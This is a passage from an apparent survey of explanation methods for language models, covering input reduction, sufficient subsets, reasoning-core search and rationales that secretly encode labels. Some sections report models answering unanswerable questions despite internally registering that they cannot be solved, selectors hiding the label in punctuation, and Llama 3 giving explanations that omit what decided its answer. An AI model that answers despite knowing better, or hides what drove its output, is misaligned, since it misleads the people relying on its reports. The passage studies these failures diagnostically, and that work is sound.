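The first sum trains the model to predict the correct label y for each ordinary example x. The second trains it to be uncertain about reduced examples x̃ by increasing the entropy H of its predictions, which is highest when the model spreads its probability evenly over the possible answers. The constant λ sets the balance between the two sums.

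Accuracy on ordinary examples barely changed, going from 77.41 to 78.03 on SQuAD, from 85.71 to 85.72 on SNLI and from 61.61 to 61.54 on VQA. The remnants grew from 2.27 to 4.97 words on SQuAD, but only from 1.50 to 2.20 on SNLI and from 2.30 to 2.87 on VQA. The Tesla question now shrank to "spend Astor money on?", with a confidence of 0.52. People's score on the SQuAD remnants rose from 31.72 to 51.61, still far below their 80.58 on full questions. Training on randomly shortened texts gave no such benefit, so the improvement depended on training the model on the particular fragments it had been overconfident about.

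Overconfidence does not seem to be the only cause of nonsensical remnants, because questions also shrink to a few tokens when the model's confidence is likely to be better calibrated. *On the Transferability of Minimal Prediction Preserving Inputs in Question Answering* (Longpre, Lu and DuBois, 2020) tested BERT and a similar model, XLNet, both pretrained on large amounts of general text, which tends to improve calibration. SQuAD questions still shrank on average from 11.54 tokens to 2.32 for BERT and 2.65 for XLNet. In 85% of cases BERT was more confident about the remnant than about the full question, though the search favours that outcome.

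The most common SQuAD remnant, at 40%, was the empty string. In those cases the model can produce the answer from the paragraph alone, without the question. The same kind of default prediction distorted Carton and colleagues' scores.

Longpre and colleagues also found that the remnants are far from random. Models trained from different random starting points produced remnants with 57.1% overlap, against 13.8% for randomly shortened questions. When a model trained on one dataset received remnants that another model had made from a different dataset, its scores were 46.6% closer to its scores on full questions than with random fragments. Training models to be unsure about remnants lowered their F1 on other datasets by 2.7 points on average. The effect varied a lot between datasets, so this is weak evidence that the training does harm, but reasonable evidence against assuming that the training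 makes a model better at the task. Longpre and colleagues suggest that some remnants contain signals that models can use but people can't read.

### Sufficient input subsets

A related method sets a stricter standard for what must survive. Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *What made you do this?*, look for sufficient input subsets: small sets of words that keep the model's confidence at or above a threshold τ when everything else is masked. They want a collection of non-overlapping subsets that meets three conditions:

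1. each subset alone gives a confidence of at least τ;
2. no smaller part of a subset does so;
3. after masking all the subsets, the confidence is below τ.

Checking every combination of words would take too long, so the method approximates. It repeatedly masks the word whose loss lowers confidence least, until no words are left. It then restores words in reverse order until the confidence reaches τ, and the restored words form the first subset. The method masks them and repeats the search on the rest of the text. This guarantees only a weaker form of the second condition, that no single word can be dropped from a subset.

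In the invented film review, suppose that τ is 0.85, that "moving" alone scores 0.87, and that masking has the same effect as deletion. The first subset is "superb", which scores 0.90, and the second is "moving". The search then ends because the review without both words scores only 0.60, which is below τ. The method reports both words, which leave-one-out missed, as separate pieces of evidence.

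The search continues after the first failure, unlike input reduction. Suppose "superb, not bad" scores 0.93, but deleting either "not" or "bad" lowers the score below 0.85, since "superb, bad" is a mixed verdict and "superb, not" is confusing. A search that stopped there would return all three words, even though "superb" alone is enough.

Carter and colleagues replace masked words with an average value, and they return no subset if a fully masked input reaches τ. A similar rule would improve input reduction for question answering. In the 40% of SQuAD cases where BERT needed no question, the method would report that the paragraph alone was enough instead of returning an empty string as an explanation.

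On beer reviews, the subsets were readable. Those for positive aroma predictions included "grapefruit, mango, pineapple" and "smell, amazing, wonderful". But the sentences that human annotators had marked as giving the reviewer's opinion of the aroma were often not enough to preserve the model's prediction, and a subset that was sufficient for one model was usually insufficient for another with a different architecture.

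The readability probably comes more from the reviews than from the method. *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (Carter, Jain and colleagues, 2020) applied the same search to small photographs and found scattered pixels that people could not interpret. Models classified images as accurately with 95% of the pixels masked as with none masked. New models trained only on the remaining pixels also did nearly as well on test images, which suggests that the pixels contain real statistical patterns and not just quirks of one network. However, a trained model had chosen which pixels to keep, so their positions could have revealed the label.

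### Does the effect persist in large language models?

The nearest equivalent for generative models comes from Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024), in *Evil twins are not that evil*. They took Wikipedia passages that broke off mid-sentence, recorded how the model continued them, and deleted tokens one at a time as long as the continuation stayed exactly the same. With the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, they could remove 23.8 of 39 tokens on average, or 61%, often leaving what they call telegraphic text. Five other models, with 1 to 12 billion parameters, gave similar results.

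The effect persists in a milder form, with about 15 tokens remaining rather than one or two. One reason may be that the model had to reproduce a whole phrase, which is harder to do by chance than choosing one of three labels. Rakotonirina and colleagues didn't check whether people could predict the continuation from the remnant, so their result doesn't show that the remnants were nonsense in Feng and colleagues' sense.

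With a stricter test, the remnant can be informative. Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour (2026), in *How Much Prompt Is Enough?*, shortened the worked example in a prompt for turning programming requests into logical formulas. They used delta debugging, a technique programmers use to find the smallest input that triggers a bug. It tries deleting large chunks first, then smaller ones. A deletion counted only if the model still gave the right formulas for two separate requests, and did so again on a repeat run. Across six models with 8 to 72 billion parameters, the search removed 65.3% of the characters on average, and up to 87.3% for the 70-billion-parameter Llama. It mostly removed prose and kept the labels and formulas that show the required format. The study tested only one prompt, but requiring a remnant to work for more than one case seems a promising way to exclude flukes.

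Removing words blindly works much less well. *CAVEWOMAN* (Adeyemi, Rossi and Dernoncourt, 2026) removed words from questions by part of speech, first articles, prepositions and the like, then everything but nouns, verbs and numbers, then the verbs too. Accuracy fell in eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and dropped to single digits when the most words were removed. The experiment overstates the effect of removing words, because the limit on answer length also shrank at each level, from 400 tokens to 20. Still, it suggests that models don't ignore most of a question. Input reduction finds the specific words that a model doesn't need in a given text.

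Indirect evidence also suggests that current models are overconfident. Unlike the SQuAD model, they can decline to answer, but they often don't. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) reports that frontier models declined only 18.6% to 41.4% of questions that lacked essential information, and *AbstentionBench* (2025) found that training models to reason made them worse at declining. The questions in these studies are coherent, unlike "did", but they are similar to less reduced questions such as "Where did the practice for the Super Bowl?"

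### Two readings of the nonsense

One can take these results as showing that input reduction makes edits it should not be allowed to make. The argument runs as follows.

1. An explanation is for a person who wants to know what in the text supports the prediction.
2. Nobody could answer the question about Astor's money from "did", so "did" cannot be what supports the answer.
3. The model met no such questions in training, so its response to one is poor evidence of how it handles a full question.
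4. An explanation method should therefore not be free to reduce a question to "did".

One can also take them as showing a real fault in the model.

1. An explanation is for someone checking the model, who wants to know what its output depends on, sensible or not.
2. The model kept its answer and its confidence after the question had lost its meaning.
3. A model that relied on the meaning would have become less sure.
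4. The model therefore relies on it less than its accuracy suggests, and a ban on such edits would hide this.

The weakest part of the argument for a ban is the inference that a model cannot be using what people cannot use. Carter and colleagues reject this inference in their work on images, where they prefer to report the features a model uses even if these look meaningless. Remnants also transfer between models and datasets, which counts against the inference. The claim about unfamiliar inputs is more serious and needs separate discussion.

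The weakest part of the argument that the model is at fault is its assumption that the model would have become less sure. The SQuAD model had to pick some part of the paragraph, and no one had trained it on questions without an answer. An unchanged answer also doesn't show that a model failed to detect the missing information. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models internally register that a problem cannot be solved and answer it anyway. A model can also use words that it doesn't need to reach the same answer, as with the sentence about Houston in Beyoncé's biography.

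## Fragments that merely state the answer

Input reduction often left words from which nobody could answer the question. A search for the smallest sufficient text can also fail in the opposite way, by returning a fragment that contains the answer. If a chain of thought includes the sentence "The answer is 42", that sentence alone is sufficient, because the model can copy the number. Feng and colleagues' test with crowd workers would not expose this degenerate solution, since anyone could answer from the sentence, but the sentence doesn't show how the model arrived at 42.

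Current models state their answers repeatedly. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a boy wants a $500 bicycle, has $100 and earns $16 a week. A 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model calculates that he needs another $400, which will take 400 / 16 = 25 weeks to earn. It then checks the division and sums up, so nine sentences of its chain of thought contain the number 25. A search for the shortest sufficient fragment could return almost any of them.

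Free-text explanations have the same weakness. *RORA* (2024), a method for scoring them, distinguishes "leaky" explanations, which give the label word for word, from "vacuous" ones, which merely combine the question and answer into a statement.

### When the answer is a phrase in the passage

In extractive question answering, the model must select a span of the passage, so the passage always contains the answer. Feng and colleagues avoided the problem by deleting words only from the question. If they had also deleted words from the paragraph about the Broncos' practice, the shortest sufficient text would have been "Stanford University", because a model that had to select a span from those two words would have little chance of answering incorrectly.

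Less extreme explanations also rely on the answer. *A Framework for Rationale Extraction for Deep QA models* (2021) reports that models often include their predicted answer in the rationale. When the researchers excluded the answer span from the comparison with human rationales, precision (the share of a model's selected words that people had also marked) fell by about 10–20% for every model. They had asked annotators not to mark the answer alone. Excluding the span makes the comparison fairer but doesn't stop a search from finding it.

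Chen, Xiao and Liu (2022), in *Grow-and-Clip*, constrain the search itself. Their example question is "Who was the duke in the battle of Hastings?", and the answer is "William the Conqueror". They reject the fragment "William the Conqueror, led" as uninformative and prefer a longer one that also mentions the duke and the battle. They score a fragment by a weighted sum:

score = α × informativeness + β × readability + γ × conciseness

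Informativeness is the word overlap (F1) between the given answer and the answer that a question-answering model finds in the fragment. Readability is 1 divided by the fragment's perplexity. Conciseness is 1 divided by the fragment's length, or minus infinity if the fragment is no longer than the answer.

This formula does little to exclude the bad fragment. "William the Conqueror, led" passes the length rule because it has four words and the answer has three, and a model would probably find the right answer in it. A separate rule excludes it by always keeping the answer and any "clue words", which are words in the passage that match or relate to the question's content words, such as "duke".

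Human raters gave the fragments average scores above 0.75 out of 1 for informativeness, conciseness and readability, although the method had cut 78.5% of the words on SQuAD and 87.2% on TriviaQA, another question-answering dataset. The fragments can also help users spot wrong answers, for example when a system claims that Einstein was born in Berlin and the evidence is that he moved there.

However, protecting the clue words makes the evidence plausible without making it faithful. The SQuAD model kept answering "Stanford University" after Feng and colleagues deleted "Broncos" from the question. Under Chen and colleagues' rule, evidence from a passage that mentions the Broncos would include the name anyway and hide that the model didn't need it. Chen and colleagues also score fragments with a separately trained model, so two systems that gave the same answer for different reasons would get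 the same evidence.

### Attainability

Nikankin and colleagues require a fragment of reasoning to be something the model might plausibly have written. This helps exclude fragments that merely state the answer to a hard problem, because a model is unlikely to write the correct answer straight after the question, and it doesn't need a list of protected words.

They first define sufficiency for a fragment T of the reasoning about a problem x. They give the model x and T, add the words "So the answer is" to make it answer at once, and sample five completions:

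sufficiency(T) = correct completions / 5

Higher is better here, unlike in DeYoung and colleagues' formula. The second score, attainability, compares the fragment's perplexity (PPL) with two reference values:

attainability(T) = 1 − [PPL(T | x) − PPL(full chain | x)] / [PPL(bare answer | x) − PPL(full chain | x)]

The bare answer is "So the answer is" followed by the correct answer. A perplexity of 2 means the model is, on average, as uncertain about each token as it would be if it were choosing between two equally likely options. The perplexities in this table are invented.

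| Text after the problem | Perplexity | Attainability |
|---|---|---|
| Full chain | 2 | 1 |
| One fragment | 4 | 0.8 |
| A less predictable fragment | 7 | 0.5 |
| Bare answer | 12 | 0 |

The first fragment scores 1 − (4 − 2) / (12 − 2) = 0.8. By construction, the full chain scores 1 and the bare answer 0, as long as their perplexities differ.

A core reasoning subsequence is the shortest selection of steps (roughly sentences), in their original order, that scores at least 0.8 on both measures. In this example, a selection needs four correct completions out of five and a perplexity of at most 4. The answer alone would produce enough correct completions, but its perplexity would be too high.

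### The other guards

Attainability isn't the only thing that keeps answer statements out of the core. Nikankin and colleagues take four further precautions:

1. They keep only problems that the model fails without reasoning, which means that at least four out of five immediate answers are wrong.
2. They delete "shortcut steps" from the chain. A step counts as one if it is sufficient by itself, if it contains the correct answer in the box that the model uses for final answers, or if it fits a pattern: an opening such as "Thus", "So" or "The", the word "answer" or "result", and a value.
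3. They cut the chain to its sufficient prefix, the shortest opening stretch that passes both thresholds. This discards later checks and second routes to the same answer.
4. They always keep the last step of that prefix.

The rule against shortcut steps probably excludes most fragments that merely state the answer, but it also removes real reasoning. The step "400 / 16 = 25" solves Chandler's problem, yet the rule would delete it because the model can copy the 25, which makes the step sufficient by itself. The core can then show at most how the model reached 400 and 16, and the model has to repeat the division when it answers.

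Nikankin and colleagues drop a chain if it no longer leads to the correct answer once its shortcut steps are removed. On HARP, a set of competition mathematics problems, this excluded about two thirds of the remaining correct chains from each of three DeepSeek models, 57% of those from OLMo-3 and 32% of those from GPT-OSS. On MATH-500, another mathematics benchmark, it excluded between 29% and 58%. The results therefore describe chains in which the model can complete the last part of the reasoning without writing it down. They may not hold for chains in which the final calculation is the hard part.

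The last step of the prefix is another weak point. The prefix fails at least one threshold without this step, so it is often the step that makes the answer reachable. If any part of the answer has leaked into the core, it is probably in this step, which the search never tests deleting.

### How small the cores are

A prefix of p steps has 2^p possible selections, too many to search exhaustively. Nikankin and colleagues delete steps one at a time and keep a deletion only if both scores stay at 0.8 or above. When no further deletion succeeds, the remaining steps are the core. They compare three ways of choosing what to delete.

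The activation-based method measures how sensitive the probabilities of each step's tokens are to the embeddings of each earlier step. It collects the steps that most influence the last step of the prefix, then the steps that most influence those, and so on. It discards everything else and then tries to delete the collected steps, least influential first. In the token-based method, another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reads the chain, picks out the steps that contribute to the answer and ranks them. The random method tries to delete each step, in random order.

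This table gives the average core size as a percentage of the prefix.

| Dataset and model | Random | Token-based | Activation-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| HARP, GPT-OSS-20B | 26.2 | 31.7 | 23.0 |
| HARP, DeepSeek 1.5B | 29.7 | 41.0 | 26.4 |
| HARP, DeepSeek 7B | 29.2 | 41.4 | 27.0 |
| HARP, DeepSeek 14B | 32.1 | 40.7 | 28.1 |
| HARP, OLMo-3-7B | 24.1 | 35.3 | 26.3 |
| MATH-500, GPT-OSS-20B | 33.4 | 42.5 | 30.8 |
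| MATH-500, DeepSeek 1.5B | 26.0 | 31.4 | 22.1 |
| MATH-500, DeepSeek 7B | 24.8 | 35.0 | 23.1 |
| MATH-500, DeepSeek 14B | 30.0 | 41.6 | 27.8 |
| MATH-500, OLMo-3-7B | 21.8 | 34.1 | 18.0 |

The activation-based method found the smallest cores in nine of the ten cases, but its lead over random order was only 1.7 to 4.0 percentage points. In the tenth case, OLMo-3 on HARP, random order found smaller cores (24.1% against 26.3%). Nikankin and colleagues describe the advantage as consistent, which is slightly too strong. Gemini's ranking did worse than random order every time, and this effect was larger. Its ranking of which steps carried the argument was a poor guide to which steps the model needed. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) gives a similar example of two self-checking steps that look equally important in the text but are not equally important to the model's answer.

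A smaller core is not necessarily a better explanation. All three methods stop at a selection from which no single step other than the last can be removed, and the smallest such selection could be the one that contains the most of the answer. Still, there is some evidence that the labels marking steps as important or removable are not just an accident of the order of deletion. Nikankin and colleagues trained small classifiers on the models' internal activations to predict these labels. Even with labels from the random-order search, the classifiers were right 75% to 83% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This result doesn't show what the classifiers detect, which might partly be how close a step comes to giving the answer.

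### What a perplexity limit lets through

Perplexity measures how predictable a text is to the model, not whether it means anything. Filler such as "Okay, so I have this problem here" is highly predictable but contributes nothing. A fragment made of such filler would have high attainability, and only the sufficiency requirement would exclude it. An unusual but decisive idea may have high perplexity because the model rarely generates it. Deletion also creates abrupt jumps, which can raise the perplexity of a clear argument.

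A more serious problem is that perplexity is an average over tokens, so predictable words can hide an answer statement. Suppose, as in the table of perplexities, that the full chain has a perplexity of 2 and the bare answer 12, and that the bare answer is ten tokens long. Put 16 tokens of ordinary opening text, also with a perplexity of 2, in front of it. If the answer statement is still as surprising as before, the perplexity of the whole is

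exp[(16 ln 2 + 10 ln 12) / 26] ≈ 3.98

and its attainability is 1 − 1.98 / 10, or just over 0.8. A fragment such as "Okay, so Chandler wants to buy a mountain bike that costs $500. So the answer is 25" could therefore pass both tests. A real model might find the answer more or less surprising in that position, but the example shows why attainability needs the rule against shortcut steps.

That rule has its own gap because it tests steps one at a time. "The answer is 21 or 25" and "It can't be 21" might each be insufficient, but together they reveal the answer. The sufficiency test also doesn't exclude a step that yields the correct answer in three out of five completions. Such steps are hard to classify in principle, since good reasoning also narrows down the options before reaching a conclusion.

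The scale works only when the bare answer is much more surprising than the full chain. If the bare answer had a perplexity of 3 and the full chain 2, a fragment at 2.5 would score just 0.5. If the bare answer were more predictable than the full chain, more surprising fragments would score higher. Keeping only problems that the model fails without reasoning makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out, because a model can give a wrong answer and still assign the right one a low perplexity.

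The target of the search is the correct answer, not the model's own. The two are the same for every chain in the study, because Nikankin and colleagues discard chains that end in a wrong answer. Targeting the correct answer suits their question, which is what a model needs to solve a problem. But someone who wants to explain a model's output is often most interested in its mistakes, and could substitute the model's own answer in the two formulas.

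The attainability threshold makes little difference between 0.6 and 0.9. Nikankin and colleagues reran the search on MATH-500 with thresholds of 0.6, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.99. The prefixes and cores stayed nearly the same size up to 0.9 but grew at 0.99, where the search had to keep inessential steps to make the text predictable. Below 0.6, the outputs were degenerate. The stable sizes may be a sign of robustness, or they may mean that the constraint rarely affects the outcome between 0.6 and 0.9 because the other guards have already removed the worst candidates. Running the search with the shortcut steps left in and attainability as the only guard would show how much the constraint contributes.

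The sufficiency threshold is less secure, because five completions are a small sample. A fragment that leads to the correct answer only 60% of the time will still get at least four out of five right with a probability of

5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.34

The search tests dozens of deletions on a long chain, so it will probably accept some by luck, and some of the reported cores are likely to be smaller than they should be. Retesting each final core with fresh completions would check for this and take little compute.

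### Minimal cores

*Uncovering the Representation Geometry of Minimal Cores in Overcomplete Reasoning Traces* defines a minimal core more loosely, as the smallest subset of steps that preserves the model's own answer. That answer can be right or wrong, so the method can be used on mistakes. But the definition has no perplexity limit, no rule against answer statements and no requirement that the model needs to reason at all. The paper's stricter standard, which preserves the model's full probability distribution, would not prevent copying either, because a model that reads "The answer is 58" is likely to be about as sure of 58 as it was after the full chain.

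By this definition, many minimal cores should consist of one step or none. One worked example asks for a² + b² when a + b = 10 and ab = 21. One step in the reasoning ends with the answer, 58, so that step alone should be enough. Another example asks whether someone would need a passport to fly from New York to Paris, which a capable model can answer without any reasoning. Yet the paper reports a core of three steps out of six for both. The search is supposed to continue until no single step can be removed, so it should have shortened these cores further. The examples look more like sensible summaries than smallest sufficient subsets.

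The paper reports that, across six benchmarks and four models, including GPT-5, 46% of steps were removable and the cores preserved the original answer in 86% of cases. The second figure is puzzling because the search accepts a deletion only if the answer stays the same, so the figure should be close to 100%.

The paper also reports that cores transfer between models. When one model received a core from another model's reasoning, it kept the answer 85% of the time, compared with 88% for full chains and 64% for random subsets of the same length. The paper presents this as evidence that cores preserve reasoning that other models can use. However, copying would produce the same pattern, because any model can read an answer from a sentence that states it. Repeating the comparison without the answer statements would help separate the two explanations.

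### Necessity-and-sufficiency pruning

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, instead test each step by replacing it with an alternative and having a model regenerate everything after it. They aim to produce shorter chains for prompting and training models, not to explain individual answers.

They start from a chain that leads to the correct answer and estimate, for each step, the probability that the chain succeeds with the step and fails without it. If the original chain always succeeds, this simplifies to

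score of a step = 1 − (average rating of the k new continuations)

A second model rates each continuation on its coherence and logic as well as its final answer. The method keeps only the steps that score above a threshold.

This method handles an answer statement at the end of a chain well. Suppose k is 10, the threshold is 0.5, and each continuation is rated 1 if correct and 0 if incorrect. After the sentence "So the answer is 25" is replaced, nine of the ten continuations still reach 25 from the earlier steps, so the sentence scores 0.1 and is removed. If replacing a crucial earlier step leaves only three correct continuations, that step scores 0.7 and is kept.

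The same test fails when the answer comes first. If a chain opens with "The answer is 25" and then justifies it, replacing the opening on a hard problem will often lead to a wrong answer, so the opening is kept. Replacing any later step does little harm because the model can still read the answer at the top, so the pruned chain could contain only the answer.

Yu and colleagues also instruct the model that writes the continuations not to repeat the final result when the calculation is already clear. This should reduce the number of answer statements, but the model may not comply. In one version of the method, they also tell the model that its next step must not have the same meaning as the one it replaces. If the original step stated the answer, the model has to avoid giving the answer at that point, which could make the statement look more necessary than it is.

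How much the pruning removes depends on the problems and the models. When the same model wrote the chains and the continuations, chains for the school arithmetic problems in GSM-8k shrank far more than chains for the much harder AIME competition. DeepSeek-V3's GSM-8k chains went from 5.4 steps to 1.3 on average, and accuracy rose from 95% to 97%, while Qwen-2.5-72B's AIME chains went only from 12.5 steps to 12.3. But when DeepSeek-V3 wrote the continuations for chains by DeepSeek-R1, the AIME chains shrank by more than half, from 157.8 steps to 68.3. Most of the pruned GSM-8k chains had a single step, since the average was 1.3. These averages don't distinguish a step that was a compact calculation from one that was little more than the answer, and Yu and colleagues don't exclude problems that the model could have solved without that step.

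### Scoring steps in the order they appear

An investigator can also measure how the model's answer changes as the chain grows, without searching for a subset. *Thought Anchors* (2025) describes a test that interrupts the model after each sentence, makes it answer at once, and repeats this 100 times. A sentence's importance is the difference between the distributions of answers before and after it. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* instead lets the model continue from each point in the chain and measures how much a step raises the probability of the model's original answer.

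Both approaches give little credit to an answer statement that comes late in the chain, without any special rule. Suppose the probability of "25" is 0.20 at the start, 0.70 after the step showing that Chandler needs $400, 0.98 after the division, and 0.99 after "So the answer is 25". The answer statement gets a credit of 0.01, although it would be sufficient by itself. An answer at the start of a chain would still get most of the credit, as it does with necessity-and-sufficiency pruning.

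The two tests can give different results for the earlier steps. When the model must answer immediately, calculations tend to get the credit, because the model has had no chance to do them yet. *Thought Anchors* cautions that earlier sentences may already have determined those calculations. When the model can continue reasoning, it can often do the division itself, so the step that set up the problem gets more of the credit.

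Sometimes no step deserves much credit. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* finds that larger models and "thinking" modes do better mainly because the answer is already likely before the first step, not because the model discovers it along the way. Every step in such a chain may score close to zero. That result is informative, but a search that always returns at least one step would still present that step as the explanation. The filter for problems that need reasoning is therefore worth keeping even in studies that don't use attainability.

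## Selected words that secretly encode the label

The methods so far explain a finished model by editing its input. In a select-then-predict system, the explanation is part of the model. One network, the selector, reads the whole text and keeps a few words as the rationale. Another, the predictor, receives only those words and outputs the label. Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola proposed this design in 2016, and most later versions train both networks together to minimise

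prediction loss + λ₁ |share of words kept − s| + λ₂ Σ |mₜ − mₜ₋₁|

Here mₜ is 1 if the selector keeps word t and 0 otherwise. The prediction loss is low when the predictor gives the true label a high probability. The other terms keep the rationale near a target length s, such as 10% of the text, and penalize scattered words. No term measures whether the selected words are evidence for the label.

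The design is attractive because the predictor never receives the dropped words, a property that Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025) call "certification of exclusion" in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*. But dropped words can still affect the prediction through the selector, which receives the full text.

### How a full stop can come to mean "positive"

The invented film review "A slow start, but a superb and moving film." contains a comma and a full stop. A system could classify it as follows.

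1. The selector reads the whole review and detects that it is positive.
2. It keeps only the full stop. In a negative review, it would keep only the comma.
3. The predictor, which has learned to associate a full stop with "positive" and a comma with "negative", outputs "positive".

The predictor is now as accurate as the selector, and the rationale is as short as possible. But a reader learns nothing about the film from the punctuation. Yu, Chang and colleagues call this failure degeneration in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019). They give another example, in which the selector keeps the first word of a text for one label and the last word for the other.

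Such a code can arise by accident. Suppose 100 positive and 100 negative reviews all contain a full stop, and an untrained selector keeps it in 30 positive reviews and 20 negative ones. Of the rationales with a full stop, 60% then come from positive reviews, even though only half of the reviews are positive. The predictor learns this weak association. The selector can now lower the loss by keeping the full stop in more positive reviews and fewer negative ones, which strengthens the association.

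*FR* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) shows a trained system that kept only a hyphen from a review complaining of "stale cereal grains", yet correctly predicted a negative rating for aroma. The paper also reports that rationales were best when the predictor's learning rate was about a fifth of the selector's. This fits the account above, since a slower predictor has less chance to learn from the selector's early, nearly random choices.

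Better training would not necessarily help. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) prove in *Have We Learned to Explain?* that the best solution keeps at most one feature per input if the input fully determines the label, there are at least as many features as labels, and the penalty grows with each feature kept. When they ran the L2X system on images of handwritten digits, it kept a single pixel from each image, and its predictor still identified the digit with 96.0% accuracy.

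### Colour words in beer reviews

Yu, Chang and colleagues tested Lei and colleagues' system for degeneration on passages about a beer's appearance. They counted ratings above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1 as positive. They penalised rationales with more than three separate pieces or more than 20% of the words.

The selector tended to keep colour words. One reviewer praised a beer's "huge tan head" and "thick lacing", but the selector kept "dark-brown/black color". Most of these passages begin with the beer's colour, so a colour word is nearly always available. Yu, Chang and colleagues think the selector used some colours to signal "positive" and others to signal "negative". The predictor was right 76.4% of the time, compared with 82.3% for a model that read the full text. With their remedy, accuracy was 80.4%, and the selector kept "huge tan" and "thick lacing" from this review.

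This is suggestive but not conclusive, because colour can be real evidence about appearance, as in "washed out yellow". Measuring how well colour words predict the rating across the reviews as a whole would have helped settle the question.

Another experiment in the same paper gives stronger evidence. The selector received an extra input, the label that an ordinary classifier had predicted from the full text, and could keep only about eight words on average. The predictor reached 87.0%, compared with 87.1% on full texts. But a separate network that saw only the dropped words reached 85.8%, compared with 83.1% when the selection was random. The selector had therefore kept less of the evidence than random selection would, yet the predictor did almost as well as on full texts, which is hard to explain unless the selected words encoded the label.

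### A formal definition

Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, separate what the kept words say from what the choice of words gives away. Let v be a set of positions in the text, x_v the words there, and E_v an indicator that equals 1 when the selector keeps exactly those positions. A selector encodes the label y if, for some rationales that it produces with nonzero probability, y still depends on E_v once the words are known. In that case

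P(y | x_v = a, E_v = 1) ≠ P(y | x_v = a)

The left side uses the words a and the fact that the selector chose them, while the right side uses only the words. Under the punctuation code, a review is positive with probability 1 if the selector chose a full stop, but with probability 0.5 if we know only that the review contains one.

The definition also covers a less obvious case. Suppose a, b and c are independent coin flips, each 0 or 1. When c is 1, the label matches a 90% of the time, and when c is 0, it matches b 90% of the time. A selector keeps a when c is 1 and b when c is 0, but never keeps c. If it keeps a, and a is 1, the label is 1 with a probability of 0.9. But knowing only that a is 1 gives

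0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.7

because the label depends on b half the time. The difference of 0.2 comes from c, which the explanation hides. Jethani and colleagues call an input like c a control-flow feature, and prove that joint training favours leaving it out.

Puli and colleagues found the same omission in a language model's explanations. They gave Llama 3 reviews that described a day with one adjective and a film with another, followed by either "that is it" or an instruction to swap the adjectives. They asked the model for the sentiment and every word it had used to decide. In more than 70% of cases, Llama 3 listed the adjective that applied to the film but not the sentence that determined which adjective applied.

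Many people would probably highlight the same word, which shows how strict the definition is. A selector that keeps "superb" in most reviews but not in "hardly superb" also encodes the label, because its choice depends on "hardly", which it may not show. Both kinds of highlight mislead a user who reads nothing else, but the full stop misleads much more because it isn't evidence at all, while the adjective is at least part of the evidence.

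### Where does the information about the output come from?

This question separates label encoding from the degenerate solutions in the two previous sections.

| Kept text | Source of the information | A check |
|---|---|---|
| "The answer is 25" | The kept words, which state the answer | Change 25 to 30 and see whether the model's answer changes too |
| "did" | Mostly the paragraph, which the search left intact, or the model's default prediction | Delete "did" as well and see whether the answer stays the same |
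| "." | The selector's choice, made after reading the whole review | Keep the full stop in every review and see whether accuracy falls to chance |

Input reduction searches for words after training ends, so the model cannot learn a new code from the search. In a select-then-predict system, the predictor learns from the selector's choices throughout training.

Jethani and colleagues turned the last check into a general test, EVAL-X. They train a separate evaluator on inputs in which a coin toss decides whether to keep each feature. The pattern of kept features then carries no information about the label, so the evaluator has to learn from the features' values. When it received L2X's single pixels, accuracy fell from 96.0% to 11.4%, barely above the 10% expected from guessing among ten digits. Jethani and colleagues also trained the predictor in their own system, REAL-X, in the same way, and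 REAL-X scored 86.7% on the same test.

EVAL-X can still miss a code. It averages the log of the probability that its evaluator gives to the true label. If a selector may keep only one feature in the coin-flip example, the selector that hides c scores 0.9 ln 0.7 + 0.1 ln 0.3 ≈ −0.44. A selector that always keeps a can't encode anything, because its choice never varies, but it gets a lower score of 0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.3 ln 0.3 ≈ −0.61. Puli and colleagues found that REAL-X itself hid the control-flow feature in at least 80% of simulated cases when it could keep only one feature.

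An explanation can also encode the label in words that look like evidence. In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) took the labels a model had predicted and, without using the model again, built explanations from tokens statistically associated with those labels. With ten tokens per film review, the EVAL-X evaluator recovered the label 83.7% of the time, often enough for the tokens to pass as a genuine explanation.

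Puli and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty from the EVAL-X score. The penalty is α times the mutual information between the label and E_v, given the kept words, so it is zero when there is no encoding. They prove that, with a large enough α, the penalized score ranks any encoding selector below any non-encoding one. But the α required depends on the pair of selectors, and it may be very large when the encoding is very weak. They used α = 20 throughout, which worked on their known examples. The penalty also has to be estimated with trained models, and a large α magnifies their errors.

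### Three training remedies

Yu, Chang and colleagues' remedy, complement control, adds a third network that learns to predict the label from the dropped words. The selector's training then includes the penalty

max(0, loss from kept words − loss from dropped words + h)

where h is the required gap. These numbers are invented, with h = 0.5.

| Kept words | Loss from kept words | Loss from dropped words | Penalty |
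|---|---|---|---|
| "." | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| "superb", "moving" | 0.10 | 0.65 | 0 |

The punctuation code leaves "superb" and "moving" among the dropped words, where the third network can use them. To avoid the penalty, the selector has to move them into the rationale. In the experiment where the selector received a predicted label, complement control reduced accuracy on the dropped words from 85.8% to 73.6%, while the predictor's accuracy fell only from 87.0% to 85.3%.

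Complement control assumes that a short rationale can hold nearly all the evidence. When Yu, Chang and colleagues matched technical questions about Ubuntu, where many words are informative, the dropped words remained about as useful as the kept ones (48.4 against 48.6 on a measure of retrieval quality). Complement control can also miss a hidden control-flow feature. In the coin-flip example, b and c carry no information about the label when the label depends on a, so the dropped features look harmless. Puli and colleagues prove that tests that predict the label from the dropped features can give such a selector a perfect score.

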